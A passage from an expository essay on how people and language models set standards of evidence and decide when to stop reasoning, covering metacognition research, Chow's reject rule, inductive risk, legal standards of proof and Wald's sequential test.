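# Whether language models can set standards of evidence and decide when to stop reasoning

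## What is epistemic regulation, and where could it happen in a language model?

Epistemic regulation is controlling one's own reasoning by setting a standard of evidence for a conclusion and deciding when reasoning or inquiry has met it. People do this all day, mostly without noticing, and do it differently for different questions.

A nurse at a pub quiz is asked what year the Suez Canal opened. She thinks it was 1869, a teammate nods, and she writes it down. A blank scores no better than a wrong answer, so even a wild guess would have been worth writing. The next morning she has to work out a dose of paracetamol for a small child. She remembers the amount per kilogram and is surer of it than she was of the canal date. She looks it up anyway, does the multiplication twice, and weighs the child again because the weight in the notes is three months old. If the reference book and the doctor's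 note disagree, she rings the pharmacist before giving the child any.

Confidence alone cannot explain where she stopped, since she went on checking the answer she was surer of. Her behaviour makes sense as four tasks:

1. Choosing a standard. The dose needs more support than the quiz answer, and of a different kind: a reference book, where a nod was enough for the canal. This is the justification standard. Expressed as a minimum probability of being correct, it is a threshold.
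2. Estimating how far the evidence at hand goes.
3. Comparing the estimate with the standard, which settles whether the evidence is sufficient for this conclusion.
4. Acting on the comparison: concluding, continuing, or leaving the question open. A rule that fixes this choice at each step is a stopping rule. Declining to answer, or stating that the matter is undetermined, is abstention.

Each task can fail while the others succeed. One nurse sets a fitting standard but misreads the label and feels certain. Another reads the evidence correctly but requires too little of it. A third, on a busy ward, knows the check is incomplete and gives the dose anyway. In each case, an observer sees a nurse who reached a conclusion before the evidence was sufficient (premature closure). If the nurse then writes "dose verified" after consulting only her memory, she also presents as established what the evidence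 only suggests (overstatement). Too much checking also harms the child, who is in pain while the nurse checks.

Many hospitals also require a second nurse to check certain doses. A nurse who obeys that rule is following a standard that someone else has stated. It takes a different ability to notice, without a rule, that a dose needs a second check and a quiz answer does not. A nurse who has the right standard, whether from a rule or her own judgment, may still stop before she has met it.

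### Monitoring and control

In *Metamemory*, the psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990) modeled this loop by splitting thinking into two levels. The object-level does the work of reading, remembering or calculating, and the meta-level keeps a running model of that work. Monitoring carries information about how the work is going up to the meta-level. Control carries information back down to start an action, keep it going or end it. A system can have either without the other. For example, a spy may know everything but be unable to change anything, and a machine may run with no feedback.

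Their running example is a student preparing for an exam. She first decides how well she needs to know each item, her "norm of study", which is a kind of justification standard. After each attempt she judges her present mastery, and she stops when that judgment reaches the norm. People do this rather badly. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens recount, college students were told to study each item until they were sure they would get it right on a later test, but they recalled 49% of the items. The recall score alone doesn't show whether the students felt sure without good grounds, which would be a failure of monitoring, or quit before they felt sure, which would be a failure of control.

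Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, found a way to measure the parts separately. In their model, a person retrieves a best candidate answer and estimates the probability that it is correct, P_a. The gains for right answers and the penalties for wrong ones determine a criterion, P_rc. The person gives the answer if P_a is greater than P_rc and withholds it otherwise. These parts match the nurse's list nearly item for item, except that the person in this model cannot look for more evidence.

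They tested it on 71 undergraduates with 60 general-knowledge questions. In the first round, the students had to answer every question and rate how likely each answer was to be right. In the second round, they could skip questions. Both groups won one shekel for each right answer, but one group lost one shekel for each wrong answer and the other lost ten. The heavier penalty made students answer fewer questions, 26.9 on average against 30.9, so coverage (the share of questions answered) was about 45% instead of 52%. Of their answers, 88.7% were right, against 81.4% in the group with the lighter penalty, after adjusting for a difference between the groups in the first round. Nobody had told the students how likely an answer had to be right before they gave it. They worked out from the payoffs that they should be stricter, which is a modest case of choosing a standard.

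A simulation by Koriat and Goldsmith shows that a stricter threshold for answering raises accuracy but withholds more correct answers. Suppose a person's confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and is always accurate, so that 70% of the answers held with 70% confidence are right. If the person answers only when confidence is at least t, coverage is 1 − t, the accuracy of the answers given is (1 + t)/2, and the correct answers given, as a share of all questions, are (1 − t²)/2. Raising t from 0 to 0.5 lifts accuracy from 50% to 75% and cuts that share from 50% to 37.5%. At t = 0.9, accuracy is 95% but the share is only 9.5%.

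*Meta-Reasoning* (Ackerman and Thompson, 2017) extended the Nelson and Narens scheme from recall to problem solving, which takes longer. It compares the regulation of reasoning to a thermostat, with a sense of certainty or doubt switching mental effort on and off. A confident reasoner acts, an unsure one gathers more information or tries another approach, and one who feels unequal to the problem seeks help or gives up. This sense of certainty is not very reliable, because answers that come to mind quickly feel right whether or not they are. People also lower their standard as time passes. They start by answering only when they are confident, but in some experiments they eventually gave answers they held with 20% confidence, even though they were allowed to say "I don't know". Human behaviour therefore illustrates the process of regulation but is a doubtful guide to how well it should work.

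### How a language model answers and stops

Research on language models has borrowed this vocabulary loosely. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field and found no agreed definition. "Metacognition" often means only that a model looks over its output and revises it. A model can do that without applying any standard of evidence, so it helps to go through what a model does.

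A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The answer ends when the program picks a special end token or reaches a length limit. The chance that the program picks the end token at any point depends on the probability the network gives it there. This procedure neither requires nor rules out a separate step that compares the evidence with a standard. The network does a great deal of computation before each token, and some of it could amount to an estimate of how well supported the answer is.

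The probabilities depend on the network's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pre-training adjusts them until the network predicts a very large body of text well. Post-training then shapes how the model responds to requests, mainly in two ways. In training by examples, the model learns to imitate good answers. In training by reward, the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

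Either form can make abstention more common or nearly eliminate it. If training gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". Tests of finished models often use the same scoring. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) objects that such tests ignore whether a model should have answered, so a model that makes up answers where it has no reliable evidence can score the same as one that declines. In a clinic, a model that admits it has no reliable information about a drug interaction is far safer than one that invents a dose and attaches 80% confidence to it.

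Reasoning models are language models that developers have post-trained to write a long text, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. This training relies largely on rewards for solving problems with checkable answers. A marker closes the trace, so a reasoning model has two stopping points, the end of the trace and the end of the answer. Traces often contain phrases like "wait, let me check that", which look like monitoring and control put into words.

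Agents have additional points at which they can stop. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt what they do. A language model becomes an agent with the help of a harness, a program that builds the model's prompts, calls tools such as a search engine, and repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing. For an agent, continuing can mean running another search or asking the user a question, which is closer to the nurse's phone call than to thinking for longer.

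Researchers can measure a model's confidence by calculating it from the token probabilities, asking the model to state a number, or sampling many answers to one question and counting how often they agree. For any of these measures, calibration is how closely the model's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days for which she gave an 80% chance.

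Deciding which questions to answer requires resolution, the degree to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Liu and colleagues call this metacognitive sensitivity. Good calibration is not enough. Koriat and Goldsmith give the example of a person who assigns 50% to every answer and gets half of them right. This person is perfectly calibrated but can't use those ratings to choose which answers to withhold. Someone who assigns 41% to every right answer and 40% to every wrong one is terribly calibrated, but a cut-off between the two numbers would separate right answers from wrong ones without error. Following an instruction such as "answer only if you are at least 90% sure" requires both calibration and resolution, because the confidence ratings must be roughly accurate and must differ between right and wrong answers.

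### Where regulation could sit

When a system built on a language model abstains when it should, the regulation could happen in any of five places, or in several at once.

Epistemic regulation could be encoded in the weights. Post-training may teach a model to require more evidence for a drug dose than for a quiz answer, even without instructions or visible reasoning. Training can change at least part of this process. Liu and colleagues report that models express their uncertainty more faithfully when reinforcement learning also rewards them for judging their own accuracy well.

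Epistemic regulation could also happen in the written reasoning. Each token in a reasoning trace becomes input for the tokens after it, so a sentence such as "the weight may be out of date" can change what the model writes next and where it stops. Such a sentence can also have no effect on the outcome.

A developer can also write a threshold into the prompt, or a list of documents that an answer must rest on. Liu and colleagues describe a milder version, in which the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) tells the model that it has good metacognition. This also made the model's expressions of uncertainty more faithful. When the standard is in the prompt, a person chose it and the model at most applies it.

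A program around the model can take over more of the regulation, for example by accepting only answers whose confidence score passes a threshold, or by limiting an agent to ten searches. Researchers have also trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input, and used it to improve decisions about when to call a tool. Liu and colleagues count this as an outside intervention, not a judgment by the model. That seems right, although the probe could work only if the network's activity contained some usable information about when a tool was needed.

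Finally, the user may do the regulating, by asking for sources or calling the pharmacist. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that fluent systems shift the work of evaluation onto their users and also make it easier to skip.

The four tasks can happen in different places. For example, a pharmacy's chatbot might have a prompt that sets a 95% confidence threshold. The model returns an answer with a confidence score, a program compares the score with the threshold and blocks the answer, and the customer decides to phone a doctor. The whole arrangement regulates quite well, but the model has only estimated the confidence. Similarly, a hospital's strict double-check rule can keep doses safe even when a nurse never doubts herself, so the safe doses aren't evidence that she is cautious.

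Even when no prompt or program has supplied the standard of evidence, there is still a dispute about whether the model assessed the evidence. A model can write "the evidence is insufficient" because it made that assessment or because such sentences are common in similar contexts, and we can't tell which from the text alone.

*Metamemory* deals with a related difficulty in people, whose reports about their own minds are often wrong. Nelson and Narens compare introspection to a telescope, which a person can trust, as early astronomers did, or study to learn where it is accurate and where it distorts, as a student of optics does. They took the second approach and checked people's reports about their memories against what they could later recall or recognise.

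## How should a standard of evidence be set?

The simplest way to set a standard is to treat answering as a bet. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining earns nothing. The penalty λ (the Greek letter lambda) can be any number from zero up. Someone whose answer has probability p of being right can expect to gain, on average,

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ.

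Answering is better than abstaining when this number is above zero, which happens when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). When p equals λ/(1 + λ), the two are equally good.

At a confidence of 0.8, answering earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points if λ is 1. If λ is 9, it earns an average of 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0 points, so a person with the same evidence should leave the question blank. Answering is worthwhile only when the odds of being right are better than λ to one, which puts the confidence threshold at 0.5 when λ is 1 and at 0.9 when λ is 9. In the pub quiz, a wrong answer lost no more points than a blank, so λ and the threshold were both zero.

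The rule is older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best policy for a pattern-recognition system that can reject an input instead of labelling it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states Chow's rule with a penalty of 1 for an error and c for a rejection. The system should give its most probable label only if that label's probability is above 1 − c. In the bet above, a wrong answer scores 1 + λ points less than a right one, and abstaining scores 1 point less. Dividing both differences by 1 + λ sets the penalty for an error to 1 and gives c = 1/(1 + λ), so the threshold 1 − c is again λ/(1 + λ).

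A system can follow the rule with only a rough sense of its own confidence, as long as it is right about whether the probability is above or below the threshold. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that if c is 0.2, it is enough to know that the probability is above 0.8. The decision is the same whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

If p is the true probability of being right and the system follows the rule exactly, then the accuracy of the answers it gives will be at least as high as the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) includes this result but warns that a trained model may meet neither condition. The same is true of people. Koriat and Goldsmith's students who faced the ten-to-one penalty should have answered only when their probability of being right was at least 10/11, or about 91%. Their accuracy was about two percentage points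 lower, so they probably gave a few answers that fell below this threshold, although a gap that small could be chance.

Abstaining usually does some harm too, since a child who gets no dose stays in pain. If the penalty for abstaining is d points, the threshold falls to (λ − d)/(1 + λ). With λ at 9, a penalty of 1 lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8, and a penalty of 4 lowers it to 0.5.

The values of λ and d still have to be chosen. An experimenter can state λ in the prompt, as *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) does, and a developer can build a single value of λ into the training rewards. In all other cases, someone has to judge how bad each kind of error is.

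### Who should judge how bad an error is?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid making a value judgment about how much evidence is enough. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is an ethical matter. In his example, we would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

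Statisticians set a standard of evidence explicitly when they pick a significance level. A researcher who tests at the 5% level accepts that, where there is no real effect, about one test in twenty will seem to show one. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels, which became common without much theory behind them. He also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they didn't demand a higher probability.

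One reply is that scientists could just report the probability and let other people decide what to do about it. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) argues that this is the scientist's job. Its example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability that the batch is safe is 0.98, and that the doctor needs 0.9999 and the vet 0.95. Accepting the hypothesis that the batch is safe would mislead the doctor, and rejecting it would mislead the vet. Using the strictest standard for everyone would be too strict for people with less at stake. If the scientist reports 0.98, both can decide correctly. Choosing a single standard is even harder for a general law of nature, because people will use it in countless decisions that the scientist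 can't foresee.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.98 accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 0.98, and so still makes a value judgment, now about that hypothesis. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He didn't think this settled the matter, and counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view. Another difficulty was that scientists do seem to accept hypotheses, as when a physics textbook lists Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability to them.

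Later critics tried to narrow Rudner's claim. Wavell objected that Rudner's argument applies to medicine and other practical uses of science, but not to accepting a hypothesis purely to advance knowledge. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that the argument is flawed but defends a version of its conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

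A chatbot is much like Jeffrey's scientist, since the doctor and the vet may type the same question. Giving each of them a probability is sensible when one claim matters most. But an answer of several paragraphs contains dozens of claims, and most readers don't want a percentage after each. The model has to state some of them without a probability, so it needs a standard for choosing which. Jeffrey's advice reduces the number of value judgments a model has to make, but Rudner seems right that it can't eliminate them.

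### Truth, error and stakes

The same trade-off applies to belief, even when it goes unspoken. William Clifford argued in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) that it is always wrong to believe something on insufficient evidence. He imagined a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants, where it sinks. Clifford held that the owner would have been just as guilty if it had arrived safely, because he had no right to believe the ship was safe. William James replied in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that we aim both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that evidence can't determine how to weigh these aims against each other. Someone who cares most about avoiding error will miss many truths. James thought we may sometimes believe ahead of the evidence, when a choice is important, can't be put off, and can't be settled by evidence.

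Dale (2022), in *On Rational Jurisprudence*, presents a theorem by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran that quantifies this disagreement. Suppose each true belief earns a reward R and each false belief a penalty W. The best policy is to believe every proposition whose probability is above W/(R + W) and none below it. With R at 1 and W at λ, this is again the threshold for answering. So James and Clifford disagree, at least in part, about the size of λ. Goldman, in *The Internalist Conception of Justification*, describes the range of positions. At one end, a single error outweighs a huge amount of truth. At the other, a modest truth is as good as a modest error is bad, which makes λ equal to 1 and lets us believe anything more likely than not.

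Any threshold below certainty can let us accept a set of claims that we know can't all be true. Pawitan (2022), in *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories*, discusses the philosopher Henry Kyburg's example of a raffle with 100 tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 99% chance of losing, so a 95% threshold allows us to believe that each one will lose, even though we know one will win. A standard that suits a single claim can also be far too loose for a whole report. If a report makes twenty independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all twenty are true is about 36%.

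Philosophers also disagree about whether the stakes affect what a person knows or only what she should do. In Jason Stanley's *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), Hannah drives past her bank on a Friday afternoon and sees a long queue. She remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago, so she plans to come back the next day. In one version, nothing depends on when she deposits her cheque. In another, she will miss an important payment if the bank is closed on Saturday. Stanley holds that in the first version Hannah knows the bank will be open, but in the second she doesn't, although her evidence is the same and the bank will be open in both.

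Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath had argued for this kind of view in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification* (2002). If you know something, it is rational to act on it. With an important payment at risk, it isn't rational for Hannah to drive on without checking, so she doesn't know that the bank will open. Suppose her evidence makes it 95% likely that it will. If being wrong is five times as bad as skipping the queue is good, she needs only 83% to drive on rationally. If it is fifty times as bad, she needs 98%.

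Opponents reject the first step. They say that knowledge depends on truth and evidence, and that high stakes can make it sensible to check even what one knows. The nurse example seems to support them, because it is natural to say that she knows the amount of paracetamol per kilogram and should look it up anyway. Defenders of Stanley's view can answer that, if asked whether she knew the amount, she might well say "I'd better check".

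Both sides would tell Hannah to check, so the dispute hardly affects what she should do, but it matters more for what a model may assert. If high stakes can stop someone from knowing something, and one should assert without qualification only what one knows, then "the bank is open on Saturdays" becomes a faulty answer once the user mentions the payment. If the stakes don't affect knowledge, the answer is still fine, and the model only needs to add that the user should call the bank first.

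### What a number leaves out

Courts have long used standards of evidence. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Researchers have asked language models to apply such standards. Dale quotes the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who reported that judges who express reasonable doubt as a probability of guilt generally choose a number between 0.75 and 0.95. For those numbers, the formula implies that a wrongful conviction is between 3 and 19 times as bad as a correct conviction is good, which is a wide range for a single legal standard. Dale adds that the balance of harm and benefit differs from crime to crime, so a threshold that suits one crime may be wrong for another.

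Courts have mostly refused to express the standard of proof as a number. In *McCullough v. State* (1983), Nevada's supreme court rejected a trial judge's attempt to quantify reasonable doubt, and called the concept inherently qualitative. In *State v. Skipper*, Connecticut's supreme court objected to the use of Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The court reasoned that a presumption of innocence means starting with a zero probability of guilt, which no evidence can raise under the theorem. Dale replies that the court confused a belief with a decision. A juror can presume someone innocent by refusing to convict without evidence, while still thinking that guilt is possible.

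But Dale also proves that if a juror would acquit after hearing no testimony and convict after hearing some possible set of testimony, then some set of starting probabilities makes her look like a perfect follower of Bayes' theorem with a fixed threshold. This includes a juror who convicts as soon as two witnesses have spoken, whatever they say. Posner wanted jurors to begin at 50%, but a juror could do that and still treat any testimony as strong proof of guilt. A 95% threshold therefore restrains a juror very little unless something also restrains how she arrives at 95%. The same is true for a model that writes "95% confident" and then answers.

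Even an accurate probability can seem like the wrong kind of evidence. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with a thousand spectators, of whom only 499 paid. There are no tickets or receipts. The organiser sues one spectator at random. The probability that this man sneaked in is 50.1%, more likely than not, yet almost nobody thinks he should lose. Pawitan gives a similar case in which 60% of self-employed businessmen cheat on their taxes. If that figure were enough to find against Mr. John, who is self-employed, it would be enough to find against all the others too. The figure also depends on which group he is counted in. Mr. John goes to church, and perhaps far fewer churchgoers cheat.

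One explanation is that the evidence doesn't depend on what this particular man did. If he had paid for his seat, the number of gatecrashers would still count against him almost as strongly. A witness would probably not have reported seeing him climb the fence if he had paid. This can't be the full explanation, because courts accept DNA matches, whose strength also comes from a statistic, the rate at which a random person would match. A DNA match does at least depend on who left the sample. Pawitan stresses that it still leaves a jury with specific questions, such as whether the suspect has an alibi or whether someone planted the evidence. The jury's doubt comes from those questions, and making the match a thousand times rarer wouldn't answer them.

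Some legal theorists conclude that proof is a comparison between stories, in which the court asks whether the prosecution's story is sufficiently more plausible than the defence's. Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, argues that this view is compatible with probability, because once judgments of plausibility are consistent, comparing two stories amounts to dividing the probability of one by the probability of the other. That seems right, but the ratio doesn't determine whether the prosecution's story reaches a given threshold of probability. If the prosecution's story has a probability of 0.4, the defence's has 0.1, and stories that neither side told share the other 0.5, then the prosecution's story is four times as likely as the defence's but still more likely false than true.

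John Maynard Keynes, the economist, gave a name to part of what is missing in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence, meaning roughly how much relevant evidence there is. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. (Lazic notes that writers on probability also use "weight of evidence" for the logarithm of the odds, which is a different thing.)

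Two conclusions with the same probability can differ greatly in how easily one more fact would overturn them. Suppose one drug has cured three patients out of three, and another has cured 799 out of 998. A simple rule from the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance that the next patient will recover by adding one to the number of cures and two to the number of patients, then dividing the first total by the second. This gives 4/5 for the first drug and 800/1000 for the second. Both equal 0.8, so both drugs pass a threshold of 0.75. If each drug then fails once, the first estimate drops to 4/6, or about 0.67, which is below the threshold, while the second stays just under 0.8.

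One view is that weight matters only because it helps us judge whether to look further. If a doctor must choose now and can learn nothing more, she does best by going with the probabilities, however little evidence lies behind them. The rodeo fits this view fairly well, since the organiser could have looked for witnesses and didn't. The raffle fits less well, because we have all the relevant evidence about a fair raffle before the draw, yet it still sounds odd to say that we know our ticket will lose. Weight explains some of our discomfort with bare statistics, but probably not all of it.

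So a standard has to specify what kind of evidence counts, how complete it must be, and how probable the conclusion must be, which makes it hard to write down in advance. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) describes how the law handles a similar problem with conduct. A law can forbid driving above 25 miles per hour, which is easy to apply but doesn't account for the circumstances, or it can forbid driving too fast for the weather, which accounts for the circumstances but needs someone to judge them. A 95% threshold is like the speed limit, while "enough evidence for a child's dose" is like the weather rule because someone has to judge how much is enough.

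### Does the thinker need to see the reasons?

Philosophers also disagree about what it takes to meet a standard. Internalists hold that whether a belief is justified depends only on what is internal to the thinker. Some count only what she can find by reflection as internal, while others count her whole mental life. Externalists hold that justification can also depend on facts outside her view, such as whether her way of forming beliefs usually leads to the truth.

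The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* covers the best-known cases on each side. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no reason to think he is clairvoyant. Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. To many people this belief seems unjustified, because from Norman's point of view it is no different from a hunch. Amia Srinivasan's example supports the other side. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, leaves a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist, but can't say why. He is racist, and she has unconsciously picked up signs of it. Srinivasan holds that Nour knows he is racist and that her belief is justified.

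An externalist can test a language model by checking how often its answers are right, while an internalist also wants to know what grounds the model had for them. Suppose two hospitals ask identical copies of a model the same question about a dose, but one hospital's medicine now comes at double the strength and nobody has told the model. Internalists must say that both copies are equally justified, because nothing inside them differs. An externalist can fault the copy at the hospital with the stronger medicine, because its method no longer works there.

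Neither view is easy to apply. Measuring reliability means choosing a set of questions, and a model may be reliable on medicine in general but unreliable on doses for children, which is Mr. John's difficulty again. Internalists have to say what counts as internal to a network. A probe may find a sign of uncertainty in a network's activity even though the model never puts that uncertainty into words. This sign might count as a reason if reasons need only be part of the model's mental life and the model has one, but it isn't clear that it counts if reasons must be open to reflection.

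Goldman distinguishes rules that evaluate beliefs after the fact from rules that guide a thinker while she decides. "A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it" is an evaluative rule, and it can be a good one even if the believer has no way to check whether the process was reliable. A guiding rule can depend only on what the thinker can tell at the time. This excludes "Believe whatever is true," which would be perfect guidance if anyone could follow it. Goldman even excludes a rule that tells people to believe whatever follows logically from their justified beliefs, because people often can't tell what follows.

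Chow's rule can serve as an evaluation or as guidance. As an evaluation, an answer is acceptable if its real chance of being right was above the threshold. But a thinker using the rule as guidance can only compare her estimate of that chance with the threshold, so an overconfident nurse can follow the guidance perfectly and fail the evaluation every time. Goldman also doubts that people can choose what to believe, and if they can't, guidance about beliefs would be of little use. This doubt applies less to answering, because giving an answer is something a person or a system does.

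### The regress of standards

The choice of a standard is itself a conclusion that needs support. A hospital that requires 99% confidence for children's doses relies on an estimate of how much harm a wrong dose does. Someone can ask how sure the hospital must be of that estimate, and then ask the same about whatever answer it gives.

Some rules for setting a standard of evidence need no probabilities, but we would still need a further standard for deciding when to use them. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed one such rule, which is to choose the policy whose worst possible result is least bad. Jeffrey objected that always following this rule means acting as if nature were out to get us. He accepted that such caution is sometimes wise, but he knew of no account of when it is.

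Goldman shows that internalists end up with a circular definition if they count a rule for forming beliefs as right only when we are justified in believing that it works best. The right rule was supposed to determine which beliefs are justified.

Foundationalists stop the regress at fixed starting points that need no further support. The ban on believing contradictions is a plausible starting point. "Use the 5% significance level" is much less plausible, although people often do stop at a convention like that. But someone with different starting points can also refuse to argue about them.

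In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman suggested adjusting rules and judgments to fit each other. We give up a rule when it leads to a conclusion we can't accept, and give up a conclusion when it breaks a rule we aren't willing to change. A hospital might require a second check for every dose, find that patients wait hours for mild painkillers, and relax the rule for those drugs. People often revise their standards this way. But a ward that has always been careless could remain so even after making its rules and judgments agree completely.

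Goldman prefers to judge a rule by its reliability. He counts it as right if it does best at producing true beliefs and avoiding false ones, whether or not anyone can show that it does. This ends the regress, because a rule can be right before anyone is justified in believing in it. His account doesn't help a thinker find the right rule, though an outside observer can use past results to compare rules. It doesn't supply λ either, because Goldman deliberately leaves open how much truth should outweigh how much error. An observer could learn from ten thousand past answers that a model is right 95% of the time about children's doses, but somebody would still have to decide whether one wrong dose in twenty is acceptable.

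## When should reasoning or inquiry stop?

Someone whose evidence falls short of the threshold can look for more or give up, and someone whose evidence has passed it may still gain from another check. Abraham Wald solved a simple version of the problem of when to stop. His *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) describes an investigator who decides beforehand what risks of a wrong choice she will accept, then collects cases one at a time until the evidence is strong enough to choose between two options.

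Statisticians call Abraham Wald's method the sequential probability ratio test. Suppose a coin lands heads either 70% or 30% of the time, and we want to find out which.

1. Choose the error rates. Say we accept a 5% chance of taking a 30% coin for a 70% coin, and a 5% chance of the opposite mistake.
2. Turn the error rates into limits. The upper limit is (1 − 0.05)/0.05 = 19, and the lower limit is 1/19.
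3. Keep track of a ratio, which is the probability of the results so far with a 70% coin divided by their probability with a 30% coin. It starts at 1. Each head multiplies it by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each tail multiplies it by 3/7.
4. Stop and choose the 70% coin if the ratio reaches 19 or more. Stop and choose the 30% coin if it falls to 1/19 or less. Otherwise, toss again.

A head and a tail cancel out, so only the lead of one side over the other matters. A lead of three heads makes the ratio (7/3)³, or about 12.7, which is too low. A lead of four makes it about 29.6, so we stop. If we accept only a 1% chance of each mistake, the upper limit rises to 0.99/0.01 = 99. A lead of five gives 69.2 and a lead of six gives 161.4, so now we stop at six. With the same coin, the stricter standard lengthens the test from an average of about 9 tosses to about 15.

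Stopping at a lead of four takes far fewer tosses on average than a test of fixed length, which would need 19 to be as accurate. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than Wald's.

These error rates hold only if the tosses are independent. A nurse who asks four colleagues about a dose has learned much less than she thinks if all four read it off the same faulty chart. The error rates also require one of the two hypotheses to be true. A fair coin will eventually give one side a lead of four, after 16 tosses on average, and we would then call it a 70% coin or a 30% coin. By Wald's ratio, 54 heads and 50 tails support the 70% coin as strongly as four heads in a row, though anyone who saw the longer record would suspect a fair coin. The test doesn't check whether either hypothesis fits, so the person using it has to.

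### What is another check worth?

The error rates don't reflect the time, money or effort each toss takes. If a toss took a day, we might prefer to guess. The value of information is how much better a person can expect to do if she sees a piece of evidence before she acts. She should gather the evidence only if that gain outweighs the time, money or effort needed to get it.

Suppose someone has a candidate answer with a 0.8 probability of being right. As before, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining earns nothing. She can run a check that is correct 90% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong. If the answer fails the check, she abstains.

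Out of 100 answers like this one, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The check passes 72 of the right answers and 2 of the wrong ones. So her answer has a 0.72 probability of being right and passing, and a 0.02 probability of being wrong and passing.

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, she averages 0.60 points by answering immediately, as we saw, and 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70 by checking first, so the check adds 0.10. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, her best option without the check is to abstain and score 0. With the check she averages 0.72 − 9 × 0.02 = 0.54, so the check adds 0.54. If checking itself deducts 0.2 points, she should answer without checking in the first case and check in the second, although her evidence is the same in both.

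It is tempting to conclude that higher stakes always make a check more valuable, but they don't:

| Penalty λ | Threshold for answering | Best result without the check | Best result with the check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 36 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An answer that fails the check has a 31% chance of being right (8 out of 26), and one that passes has a 97% chance (72 out of 74). If the penalty is 0.2, she would answer even after a failed check, and if it is above 36, she would abstain even after a passed one. The check is useless in both cases because its result can't change what she does. It is most useful when the penalty is 4, because her confidence of 0.8 is then at the threshold for answering.

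What a person gives up by making a check often depends on what else they could do with the time. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce studied this problem in a short note of 1879. As Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013) recounts, he asked how much effort to give to each of several investigations, considering how exact a result is and what resources that exactness requires. In *Economy of Research*, Peirce observed that as information becomes fuller and more precise, its value rises more and more slowly, while obtaining it takes more resources.

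When to stop working on one question depends partly on which other questions remain. Repeated measurements illustrate this, because halving the typical error of an average takes four times as many readings. If a single weighing of a child is typically off by 200 grams, the average of four weighings is typically off by 100 grams and the average of sixteen by 50. The last twelve weighings remove only 50 grams of error, and another child may be waiting to be weighed for the first time.

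### May one inquire into what one already knows?

Suppose the penalty is 9 and the answer has passed its check, so the person is 97% sure. A second check, with errors independent of the first, would raise her expected score from 0.73 to 0.85. If running it deducts 0.05 points, she should still run it. But she may already believe the answer, and some philosophers think something is wrong with investigating a question while believing one has the answer.

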